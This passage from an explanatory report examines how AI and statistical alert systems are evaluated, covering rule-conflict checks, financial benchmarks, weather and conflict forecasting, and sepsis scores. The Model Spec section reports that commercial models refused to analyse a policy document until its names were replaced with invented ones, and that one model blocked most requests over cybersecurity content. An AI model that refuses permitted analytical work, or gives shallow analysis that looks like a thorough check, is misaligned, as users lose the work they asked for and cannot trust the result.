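| Whole document, one prompt | 16 | 0 | 0% | $4.92 | n/a |
| Whole document, coding agent | 9 | 0 | 0% | $27.66 | n/a |
| Sections in original wording, proof required | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 | $58.64 |
| Sections as extracted rules, proof required | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 | $63.94 |
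| Grouped rules, plain request | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $47.46 | $15.82 |
| Grouped rules, proof required | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $55.62 | $11.12 |

Requiring proof cut the false alerts from 218 to eight. Most of the 218 were apparent conflicts that the document resolves through an exception, a worked example or a response that satisfies both rules. The whole-document prompts failed in a similar way. In one case, the model reported a conflict between permission to transform a text and the bans on certain content, although the passage on transformation explicitly states that the permission still applies there.

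Confirmed conflicts also rose from three to five. With numbers this small, that could be chance, but the fall in false alerts is far too large to be. The stricter request improved precision and doesn't seem to have discarded real conflicts, although institutions usually lose some when they raise a threshold.

The 38.5% figure depends on the judgement of two reviewers, and one of the five conflicts they confirmed is debatable. In that case, a mother describes putting her child at risk and then asks the model to say she isn't a bad mother. Under one rule, the model "may" follow norms of politeness, while another rule forbids flattery. By the definition above, these rules don't obviously conflict, because a model that declines to flatter the mother breaks neither of them. If this case weren't counted as a conflict, precision would be 31%. OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five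 reports and began internal discussions, but they didn't necessarily agree that each one was an error.

#### How many conflicts remained

VeriSpec's sensitivity has not been measured, but the overlap between its five attempts gives some indication of how much it missed. The attempts produced 17 reports, which Xie and colleagues merged into 13 distinct candidates. At most four candidates can therefore have come up more than once, so at least nine appeared in only one attempt. Xie and colleagues say that the number of candidates levelled off at the fifth attempt, but because most candidates appeared only once, a sixth attempt could well have produced new ones.

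An institution would have the same problem if it ran such a check once and treated the result as complete. Repeating the check costs little, as VeriSpec's five attempts cost $55.62 in total, about $11 each.

The choice of model also matters. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model from September 2026, produced similar findings at a higher cost. Claude Fable 5.1, released by Anthropic the same month, blocked most of the requests under its restrictions on cybersecurity content. Commercial models often refused to analyse the document in depth until Xie and colleagues replaced the company and product names with invented ones. A shallow analysis is harder to notice than a reported refusal because it can look like a thorough check that found no problems. Hospitals and police forces are likely to have similar trouble because their documents contain a lot of sensitive material.

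VeriSpec's results come from a single document, and the method relies on that document's labelled levels of authority. A hospital's policies may have no such labels, and the exceptions to a policy may be in a separate document or known only to staff. The model could then correctly demonstrate a conflict in the written policies even though everyone on the ward knows how to resolve it.

### Financial statements with missing lines

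Errors in financial accounts seem easier to find because the figures have to add up. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether language models could tell sound financial statements from faulty ones, using annual reports from 43 large US companies. Panda created the faulty versions by changing one figure by a set percentage, usually between 0.5% and 20%. The comparison between models used 43 sound statements and 62 faulty ones.

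Nine of the 14 completed runs flagged 95% to 100% of the sound statements as faulty. Seven of these, including runs by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, flagged every statement. Their sensitivity was therefore 100%, but their precision was 59%, which is the share of statements in the test that were faulty.

Most of the arithmetic behind the false alerts was correct. Panda examined the 41 sound statements that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had flagged and found that it had explained 39 of the flags by identifying a real gap between figures. The test used simplified statements that left out many lines. For Cisco, GPT-4.1 added up cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in assets that the statement didn't list. GPT-4.1 cleared only two companies, UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, whose visible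 lines happened to roughly add up.

A calculator wouldn't help with this, because the model has to recognise that a gap in the record isn't necessarily an error. Public agencies have made the same mistake by treating mismatches between people's records as debts or fraud, as a later section describes.

#### The effect of the prompt

The prompt may have encouraged the false alerts. It gave the models a checklist of simplified relationships, such as items that should add up to a subtotal, and a model could treat the visible items as the complete list. Panda also wrote a version that warns against this assumption but left the comparison across models to later work. The checklist may not fully explain the false alerts, since one model, MiniMax M2.5, also flagged every sound statement when Panda tried two other prompts.

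The Model Spec test shows how much the prompt can matter when the model stays the same. A false-positive rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and an institution that changes either one needs to measure it again. Updating the model can also raise the rate. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, flagged none of the sound statements, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged all of them under the same prompt. Panda's comparison doesn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

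#### What rounding changed

Claude Sonnet 4 also caught all 62 planted errors, but partly because of a flaw in the test. Panda raised one figure of $532 million by 0.5%, to $534.66 million. All the other figures in the statement were in whole millions, so the decimals revealed the error. Some of the model's explanations were based on the odd decimals rather than on any relationship between the figures.

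Panda then rounded the planted errors to match the rest of the statement, and Claude Sonnet 4's sensitivity fell from 100% to 79.0%. Sensitivity also fell for Qwen 3 235B, from 93.5% to 83.9%, but stayed at 66.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. False-positive rates didn't change for any of the three models, and Claude Sonnet 4 still flagged none of the sound statements. So the unrounded figures made errors too easy to find, but they don't explain the false alerts.

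The finding of no false alerts is uncertain because the test included only 43 sound statements. Panda calculates that the true false-alert rate could be as high as 8.2%. If 5% of statements were flawed and the AI detected 79% of those, its precision (the share of alerts that are correct) could then be anywhere from 34% to 100%. An audit office would need to test several hundred sound statements to narrow this range usefully.

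#### A simpler method on the same statements

Panda also tested a conventional program that checks 15 accounting relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. It caught 51.6% of the planted errors in the same sample, with no false alerts. For most purposes the program is more useful than a language model that flags everything, and it costs almost nothing to run.

The comparison favors the program, because Panda had prepared the sound statements so that these 15 relationships held exactly, which isn't always true of real filings. When Panda extended the program to 30 relationships, including some that depend on missing lines, it caught every error but also flagged every sound statement. Like the language models, it couldn't tell an incomplete list from a wrong total.

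An institution could use a program to check the relationships that must hold exactly and a language model to check the rest. Real misstatements may still be harder to find than those in the Panda benchmark, which changes a single figure at random. A fraudster who inflates revenue is likely to adjust the costs as well so that the accounts still add up.

### Longer documents

The tests on Wikipedia and the Model Spec broke the text into parts. A simpler method would be to give a model the entire collection and ask for all the contradictions. Singhal and colleagues used a benchmark called CTC-Bench to measure how well this works as the text grows.

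Researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately for each of 22 tasks and tested it on texts of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Most scores combine precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 12 tasks where the work grows in proportion to the text, such as finding the passage that answers a question, the average score fell from 0.910 to 0.788. On the 10 tasks where the work grows faster than the text, it fell from 0.851 to 0.511.

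Finding contradictions is only one of these ten tasks. The others include matching questions to documents and restoring the order of shuffled passages, so the average doesn't measure how well the model finds contradictions. In the contradiction task, the model has to find three planted pairs of contradictory claims among claims from medical abstracts. The shortest version has a median of 56 claims, which form 1,540 pairs, and the longest has 762 claims, which form 289,941.

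Some of the planted contradictions may not be real contradictions. Singhal and colleagues took a real claim and had a language model write what a different study might have found that would contradict it. In one pair, the first claim reports that about a quarter of 122 arthritis patients changed from positive to negative on an antibody test, or the reverse, over an average of 12.2 months. The second reports that 95.6% of 122 patients stayed stable over 13.4 months. Both could be accurate if they describe different groups of patients, so a careful reader might leave the pair out and lose points for it. Singhal and colleagues also expect that traces of machine writing make their version of the task easier than a realistic one.

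#### Models that passed easier tests

Block-sparse attention is one way to reduce the computation needed to process long documents. The model processes each document separately and combines them only when it deals with the question. This made almost no difference to scores on the 12 simpler tasks. On the 10 harder tasks, it lowered scores by 26.9% at 2,000 tokens and by 65.9% at 32,000, compared with the full method.

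An institution that chooses a model by how well it finds facts in long documents could therefore end up with one that is bad at comparing them. Singhal and colleagues found a similar limit in models trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. When tested at 128,000 tokens, the models kept 4% to 14% of their 32,000-token score on the harder tasks and 28% to 100% on the simpler ones.

These models are small, and much larger ones may do better at the same lengths. Still, the Model Spec test had a similar result with a far stronger model. Claude Opus 5 found no valid conflicts when given the whole document, but five when given groups of related rules.

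Checking one new policy against an archive takes far fewer comparisons than auditing the whole archive, and CTC-Bench classes this kind of search among the simpler tasks. If a hospital's archive is consistent to begin with, the hospital can avoid a full audit by checking each new policy when it is issued.

### Errors in research papers

Research papers can contain errors that aren't contradictions between two sentences, such as a faulty step in a proof or an unsuitable statistical test. SPOT, a 2025 benchmark, consists of published papers with errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model in the original tests, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and 6.1% of its error reports were correct.

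Both figures are now largely outdated. In a 2026 study, Google reports that its Paper Assistant Tool had a sensitivity of over 50% on a subset of papers in mathematics and computer science. This suggests progress over SPOT's 21.1%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because SPOT's also covers papers from other fields. Sensitivity alone can also mislead because it doesn't count false alarms, so the models that flagged every financial statement would score 100%.

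SPOT may understate the models' precision because it counts any alert outside its fixed list of known errors as false, even if the model has found a genuine error. Published papers probably contain many unlisted errors.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) asked experts to judge the alerts from a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5. The checker had a precision of 83.2% on real AI papers. It found 60% of the errors planted in papers to estimate its sensitivity.

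These two numbers come from different kinds of error, so they don't fully describe the checker. The precision figure covers real errors of the kind the checker can find. Sensitivity was measured on invented errors, so it applies to real ones only if they are equally hard to find. This affects any estimate of how many errors remain. If a checker finds 30 real errors in a batch of papers and its sensitivity is 60%, the batch contains about 50. If its sensitivity on real errors is closer to the 21% in SPOT, the batch contains about 140.

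Institutions can get a better estimate by planting errors that resemble their own past mistakes. A hospital could take discharge letters that staff have corrected, put the original errors back, and mix these letters with others. The test would still not cover the kinds of error that nobody at the hospital has noticed.

### The cost of checking alerts

In the Model Spec test, the language model cost $15.82 per confirmed conflict with the plain request and $11.12 with the demand for proof. These figures leave out the cost of having people check the model's alerts, so they don't establish that the two methods cost about the same overall.

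WikiCollide's annotators took an average of 6.5 minutes per claim, with the evidence already in front of them, and earned at least $16 an hour. At that speed and wage, one person would need about 24 hours to check the 221 alerts from the plain request, which would cost about $380. Checking the 13 alerts from VeriSpec would take less than an hour and a half and cost about $23. Including the cost of running the model, each confirmed conflict would cost about $143 with the plain request and $16 with VeriSpec. The real difference is likely to be larger, because conflicts between rules probably take longer to check than facts about architects, and lawyers cost more than $16 an hour.

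Low precision is therefore tolerable when each alert takes seconds to check, as with Lúcio Costa's age. It is much less tolerable when a reviewer has to read two policies and all their exceptions to reject a single alert. VeriSpec's requirement for a concrete situation also helps here, because a reviewer can test the situation directly and stop after thinking of one acceptable response.

Documents without an alert are harder to check. WikiCollide's annotators looked through an average of 21 passages for each claim they labelled consistent. Semnani and colleagues still don't regard that label as proof, since a contradiction could be elsewhere in Wikipedia.

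## Backtests and forecasting contests on future crises

Nobody can score a forecast of a war or a bank failure until the period it covers is over, and collecting enough such forecasts to judge a system could take decades. Developers therefore backtest their methods on past events or enter them in contests to forecast future events.

### How a backtest works and how it flatters

To run a backtest, an evaluator picks a past date, say the end of 2005, trains the system on data up to that date, and records its forecast for 2006. The evaluator then moves the date forward a year and repeats the process until the data run out.

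Revised data can give the system information that forecasters didn't have at the time. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to forecast armed conflict that had final death counts for the years up to 2023 but only provisional ones for early 2024. A method that does well on final counts may do worse in use, when staff have only provisional ones.

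Choosing a method or threshold after seeing the outcomes does more damage. Suppose there have been ten crises, and an analyst tries 200 worthless indicators, each with a 50% chance of flagging any given crisis. About two will flag at least nine crises by luck. If the analyst reports only those two, the backtest looks impressive even though neither can forecast anything.

Google Flu Trends is the best-known failure of this kind. From 2008, Google estimated current flu levels from searches for terms it had picked from millions because they matched past flu seasons. Some of these terms probably tracked winter rather than flu. In the winter of 2012–13, its US estimates reached about twice the official level, and Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

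Language models add a newer problem because their training data may include the outcome. A model trained on text from 2024 has probably been trained on many accounts of the 2023 bank failures, so it may be recalling them instead of predicting them. Telling the model to ignore that information is no safeguard, because nobody can check whether it has. A search tool can also return articles written after the supposed forecast date.

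Even after a clean backtest, a system has to beat the forecast that next month will be like this one. That forecast is usually good because war and peace both tend to last.

### Hurricanes stronger than any in the training data

Most backtests can't show how a system performs on an event unlike anything in its data, because few such events have occurred. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created such a test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by leaving the strongest storms out of a weather model's training data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

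They used FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and feeds each prediction back in to forecast further. They trained it on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this roughly meant removing every sample with a Category 3 to 5 storm. It took out a quarter of the data. As a control, they trained another version on a dataset of the same size, which kept the strong storms but had other samples removed at random.

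They trained each version five times from different starting values and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, no strong storms | About the same |
| All strong tropical storms | Far too weak |
| Strong storms in one ocean basin only | Much better than with all removed, but worse than with none removed |

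The third version, trained without strong storms, failed badly on Hurricane Lee in 2023. Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in 24 hours. Almost all forecasts from the fully trained version and the control took the storm's pressure below 970 hectopascals, the limit that Sun and colleagues used for Category 5. The third version predicted that Lee would first weaken, and kept its pressure above 980 hectopascals for all five days. When Sun and colleagues started this version from the point where a storm was already strong, it again predicted weakening, apparently back toward the range of intensities in its training data.

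Nothing in these forecasts showed that they were wrong. The version without strong storms predicted ordinary weather, weaker storms and storm tracks about as well as the others, so an evaluator who looked only at average accuracy would have passed it.

The results from single ocean basins are more encouraging. When Sun and colleagues removed only the Western Pacific's strong storms from the training data, the model still predicted that Category 5 storms there would intensify, and for three of the 13 storms it did about as well as the fully trained version. It had evidently learned from strong storms in other oceans. Storms outside the tropics didn't help, even though the training data always included some with pressures as low as those of a major hurricane. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different physics of tropical and extratropical storms.

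The researchers tested only one model, which they chose partly because it took little computing power to train 25 times. They expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because those models learn in much the same way, but they didn't test this.

#### What newer weather models have shown

A storm in April 2024 tested whether AI weather models can forecast local extremes by learning from other regions. It dropped 60 millimetres of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours, nearly twice the local maximum of 33 millimetres in the training data. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that two models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, predicted the timing correctly but forecast less rain than the local training maximum.

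The training data contained many similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. After further tests, Sun and colleagues concluded that the models had probably learned from these storms. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai. They didn't retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms, which would be the decisive test. The main European physics-based model also forecast the event quite accurately, so the case doesn't show an advantage for AI.

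For storms in general, the newest AI models outperform physics-based forecasts in some respects. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these models with the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of about 50 simulations that show the range of likely outcomes, on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, a Google DeepMind model, forecast position better than the ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. However, it underestimated peak winds, while the ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference.

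This comparison covers only cyclones that occurred, so it gives no false-positive rate for storms that never develop. NHS England's retrospective test was similarly limited to maternity units with known incidents.

AI models may not remain weak at forecasting wind speed. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a cyclone database as well as general weather data. Its developers report that it predicts storm tracks with more than a day of extra lead time over the best global models, and forecasts intensity better than a specialised regional model. They have run it live since June 2025, with forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center among the users, so it made those forecasts before the outcome was known.

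A model that is accurate on average can still do poorly on rare behaviour. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an earlier Chinese model, predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models that give probabilities beat the European ensemble on extreme heat, including record-breaking heat, in every region and at every lead time examined. The paper argues that many earlier studies reached negative results because they compared single-value forecasts designed to predict different quantities. This doesn't necessarily contradict the hurricane experiment, in which Sun and colleagues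 removed strong storms worldwide from the training data. A temperature that breaks the record in one country may be common in another, so a model's training data can include similar heat.

### Armed conflict

VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, forecasts deaths in armed conflict. Its 2023/24 challenge asked research teams to predict monthly deaths in conflicts that involve a state, either for each country in the world or for squares about 55 kilometres wide across Africa and the Middle East. Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts. They provided backtests for 2018 to 2023. In June 2024, they also submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024.

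Teams had to give a range of possible death tolls with probabilities, because a single number hides the unlikely but very deadly outcomes that matter most. A country with a 60% chance of two deaths and a country with a 1% chance of 120 deaths both have an expected toll of 1.2, but only the second needs a warning about a possible massacre.

#### Simple baselines are hard to beat

In an earlier VIEWS contest to predict the change in deaths, most models did worse than a forecast of no change. According to Hegre and colleagues, even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of conflict in places that had been peaceful.

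The newer contest had a similar front-runner. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that a benchmark called Conflictology led both the country and local rankings in February 2025, partway through the forecast year. For a country, Conflictology uses the death tolls of the past 12 months as the range of possible tolls for each coming month. The organisers planned a full evaluation after the year ended.

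Conflictology was winning even though its sensitivity to new wars in peaceful countries is zero. If a country has had 12 months without deaths, Conflictology gives a zero chance of any in the next month.

One reason is that most months have no deaths. Hegre and colleagues report none in 87% of country-months and 99% of the monthly records for local squares. Another reason is the scoring. The contest's main measure is the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better. For each possible death toll, it takes the forecast probability that deaths will not exceed that number and subtracts 1 if they did not or 0 if they did. The score is the sum of the squared differences.

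In a hypothetical example, a country at peace has a 1% chance each month of a war that kills 1,000 people that month. One forecaster always predicts zero deaths, while another states the risk exactly.

| Forecast | Score in a peaceful month | Score in a month of war | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero deaths | 0 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 1% chance of 1,000 deaths | 0.1 | 980.1 | 9.9 |

The perfect warning improves the long-run average by only 1%, and in 99 months out of 100 it scores worse than a forecast that ignores the risk. In a 12-month contest, the forecaster who ignores the risk has an 89% chance of winning on this country. So Conflictology's lead doesn't prove that outbreaks are unpredictable. The ranking mostly measures how well teams predict the course of existing wars. An agency that wants warnings of new wars should score previously peaceful countries separately.

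Beating a simple benchmark shows very little if the benchmark is poor. Another benchmark in the challenge repeated the deaths from the last observed month. In the backtest for 2023, its error was more than ten times that of a benchmark that predicted no deaths anywhere. This is presumably because its data stopped in October 2022, near the end of the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, and it carried that month's deaths through all of 2023.

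#### Old wars and new ones

According to a notice on ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, the VIEWS system correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Wars often last for years, so a copy of the previous year's list would also have got several right. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the system added.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026), a smaller study, examines forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast resembled a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. It marked 19 grid squares as likely to have more than seven deaths, but only seven did. ShapeFinder, the paper's proposed method, marked eight. An example chosen by a method's developer isn't a fair sample, but this one shows how a forecast can identify roughly the right region and still lead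 aid workers to many of the wrong places.

*The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports that its model missed the spread of fighting in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan, and issued false alerts in north-eastern Nigeria, where violence had declined. The threshold for predicting a conflict was set without hindsight, by roughly matching the number of predicted conflicts to the number in the last month of training data.

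The paper argues that some of the false alerts in Nigeria reflected a real danger, because the armed group Boko Haram's retreat in 2015 was temporary. That may be true, but the same defence could be made for any false alert. Testing it would require enough cases to check the model's calibration.

### Banking crises

Banking crises are so rare that economists can disagree about which method predicts them better, even when they use similar data. *An Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Systemic Banking Crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2019) used 45 years of data from advanced economies to compare several machine-learning methods with logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted indicators and converts the total into a probability.

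The machine-learning methods often fitted past data extremely well, but the regression made better forecasts. *Does Machine Learning Help us Predict Banking Crises?*, a summary of the same comparison, reports that this held when the economists changed the definition of a crisis, the performance measure, the indicators or the length of the sample. According to Beutel and colleagues, the regression would have predicted the 2007–08 crisis for many countries from earlier data alone. The main signs were rapid growth in credit, booming asset prices and external imbalances, such as heavy borrowing from abroad.

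Other economists, using a similar dataset, found instead that almost all their machine-learning models beat a basic regression on data the models hadn't been trained on.

Different types of test can produce such a reversal. Beutel and colleagues used a recursive test, so a method forecasting 2007 could learn only from earlier years. In cross-validation, a common alternative, evaluators divide the records into groups and test the method on each group after training it on the others. Depending on how they form the groups, a method may learn from Spain's 2008 crisis before it is tested on Ireland's. Flexible methods benefit most from this because they can pick up details that crises in the same wave share.

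Cross-validation uses scarce data efficiently and is reasonable for studying what crises have in common. But a central bank in 2006 had no records from 2008, so the recursive test is closer to the situation it faced. A longer history can also favour machine learning by providing more crises to learn from, although a bank run in 1907 may be a poor guide to one that spreads through phone apps.

The disagreement is hard to settle with so few crises. If a method catches 12 of 15, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%. A rival that catches ten could easily be just as good. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 15 crises as independent. If most of them began in 2007 and 2008, the sample is closer to one global event than to 15 separate crises.

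A regulator choosing today has a good reason to start with the regression, since staff can see which indicators raised the risk. The machine-learning model would be worth using only if it predicted better when tested forward in time on the regulator's own data.

### Language models in forecasting contests

Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of language models. The evidence changed in 2026, and most of it comes from contests to predict future events, so no model can have read the answers.

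*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,000 questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows when the forecasts are due. Software generates the questions and regularly updates them. For comparison, experts and members of the public made forecasts on a random 200 of them.

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its selected professional forecasters still beat AI models. It projected that AI would pass the platform's wider community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by July, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, which the institute runs. This was earlier than Metaculus had projected for its professionals, but the two comparisons used different questions and different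 forecasters.

Parity here means that the institute couldn't distinguish the two groups statistically. This doesn't show that they are equally good, because a test with few questions can miss even a sizeable gap. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting contests, still set a high standard. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites 2015 research by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

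On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times, hundreds of entrants took part, and AI systems also came second and fifth. The win is weaker evidence if many of the entrants were AI systems, because a large group is more likely to produce a lucky winner. The human entrants shared a prize of only $5,000, so experts had little reason to spend days on each question. Telling the Future compares the results to exhibition matches. Its author works with Preseen, a company that enters such contests.

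The companies behind the leading systems usually combine language models from several developers, have them research and debate a question, and sometimes buy data that ordinary models can't reach. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind these systems. An institution therefore shouldn't assume that a general chatbot's probabilities are as accurate as a contest winner's.

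Money made on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, is worse evidence than contest results. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, the sixth-best return in that market's history. Choosing one of the most successful traders afterwards is the same mistake as picking the two best of 200 worthless indicators.

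These companies also run backtests. They give a system a snapshot of past data, ask it about an event that has since happened, and change its instructions to see what would have improved the forecast. The system retains nothing from earlier attempts, so they can repeat this many times on the same question. But the language model's training data may include the outcome, and repeatedly adjusting the instructions to fit old questions also uses hindsight. Good results in a live contest address both problems, because the outcomes are unknown when the forecasts are made.

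#### Who chooses the questions

According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one AI forecasting system, ForecastBench takes questions from prediction markets and Metaculus, and also includes questions about professional chess players' ratings. A Metaculus series for AI systems has asked about podcast rankings. The report criticises the chess and podcast questions for their limited relevance. Such questions are convenient because they are plentiful and have clear answers, but accurate forecasts of chess ratings are little evidence that a system can forecast a hospital's risk of running out of nurses.

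Questions in the Metaculus Cup were closer to an institution's concerns. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* lists three of them: whether any US state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who hadn't been passengers on the ship MV Hondius, and how much a barrel of Brent crude oil would cost.

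In the hantavirus question, people had already done much of the work of early warning by noticing the outbreak, recognising that it might spread beyond the ship, and choosing five cases as a meaningful threshold. The AI systems then estimated a probability. That is useful, but a health agency would have needed to know about the ship before it could ask the question.

Institutions also need answers to conditional questions, such as how many patients would become infected if a hospital closed a ward. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is preparing a new test. Until the results are out, a win in the Metaculus Cup is weak evidence that AI can compare the effects of two policies.

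### Posed questions and unnoticed risks

A forecasting contest tests a system only on the crises its questions cover. Suppose 20 serious events affected an agency in a year, and the contest had questions on eight of them. A system that predicted all eight would have a perfect record on the contest's events but would have warned the agency of at most 40% of the year's serious events.

The two tasks are less distinct in weather forecasting. GraphCast and AIFS predict conditions across the whole globe, so the rain could appear in the forecast without anyone first suspecting a flood in Dubai. VIEWS similarly covers every country every month, including those that no analyst is watching. But people still have to decide in advance what these systems measure. A forecast of deaths in conflicts involving a state won't reveal a coming bank run, and Conflictology shows that a system can cover every country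 and still be unable to warn of anything new.

Language models could extend this approach to many more kinds of risk. A ministry could ask one about 50 hazards in each of 200 countries every month, for a total of 120,000 forecasts a year. Nearly all of these events would be very unlikely, whereas people usually choose contest questions because the outcome seems uncertain. A system that is well calibrated between 20% and 80% may still confuse a 0.1% risk with a 1% risk, and that error could give staff thousands of false alerts instead of a short list.

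Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can themselves formulate questions about the future and then assign probabilities to the answers. The article reports no test of whether those questions included the events that later mattered.

Such a test could require a system to submit a limited list of risks with probabilities each month. An independent panel that had not seen the lists would later record which crises occurred. Evaluators could then measure how many of those crises the system had listed, how early it had listed them, and how many listed risks came to nothing. They would need to score human analysts and a repeat of last month's list in the same way, since a system that names Sudan and the price of oil every month will often be right. A few famous early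 alerts, such as those about COVID-19, can't replace this test, because people remember the alerts that came true.

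## Checks of hospital warning scores against patient records

Hospital warning scores are the best-documented alert systems in daily use. Electronic patient records timestamp each measurement, order and treatment, so researchers can check whether an alert came before or after the crisis. Much of this research concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs and contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment improves survival, so an alert a few hours before staff recognize the condition could save lives.

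### How an external validation works

Epic Systems, a US company that supplies hospitals with electronic patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression that turns the data in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, a team led by Andrew Wong published a test of the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had not been involved in building it.

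To check a sepsis warning score, evaluators start with the stored records of every adult hospital stay in some period. They include patients who never developed sepsis because all the false alerts come from them. They take the score at each point of the stay, here every 15 minutes, using only the data recorded by then. They also need a rule for deciding whether and when each patient developed sepsis, and they ignore scores after onset. A stay counts as an alert if any remaining score reaches the threshold. The lead time is the time from the first such score to the onset of sepsis.

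At Michigan's threshold of 6, the counts were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sepsis model issued alerts for 18% of hospital stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. The count of 843 sepsis cases it caught overstates its value, because staff were already treating most of those patients. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, so about one alert in 38 was for a patient whose treatment the model could have speeded up.

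Epic had reported better figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis but not when it began, so it can't be used to tell which alerts were early.

The measured accuracy of a sepsis model depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and counted 2,366, 3,881 or 5,832 cases. The AUROC of the model's second version ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across the definitions, even though its scores were the same each time. Such choices can explain some of the gap between a vendor's figures and a hospital's. The gap is common, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally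 Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools had lower and more variable AUROCs in outside tests than in the company's own.

### Scores that follow the staff's suspicion

Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient at 10:00, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The original Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so its score jumps at 10:20 and triggers an alert. With a lab result at 11:00, the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. By the usual count, the alert came 40 minutes early, even though the doctor had suspected sepsis before the score changed.

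Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such cases. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They counted staff as having begun to act at the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test of lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis.

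| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model in the same hospital looks strong, weak or useless depending on which scores the evaluator counts. In the last row, an alert carries no information, because about 5% of randomly chosen stays would also involve sepsis. The AUROC is slightly below 0.5, possibly because Kamran and colleagues used the highest score before the cut-off, and patients without sepsis probably had more time to reach a high one.

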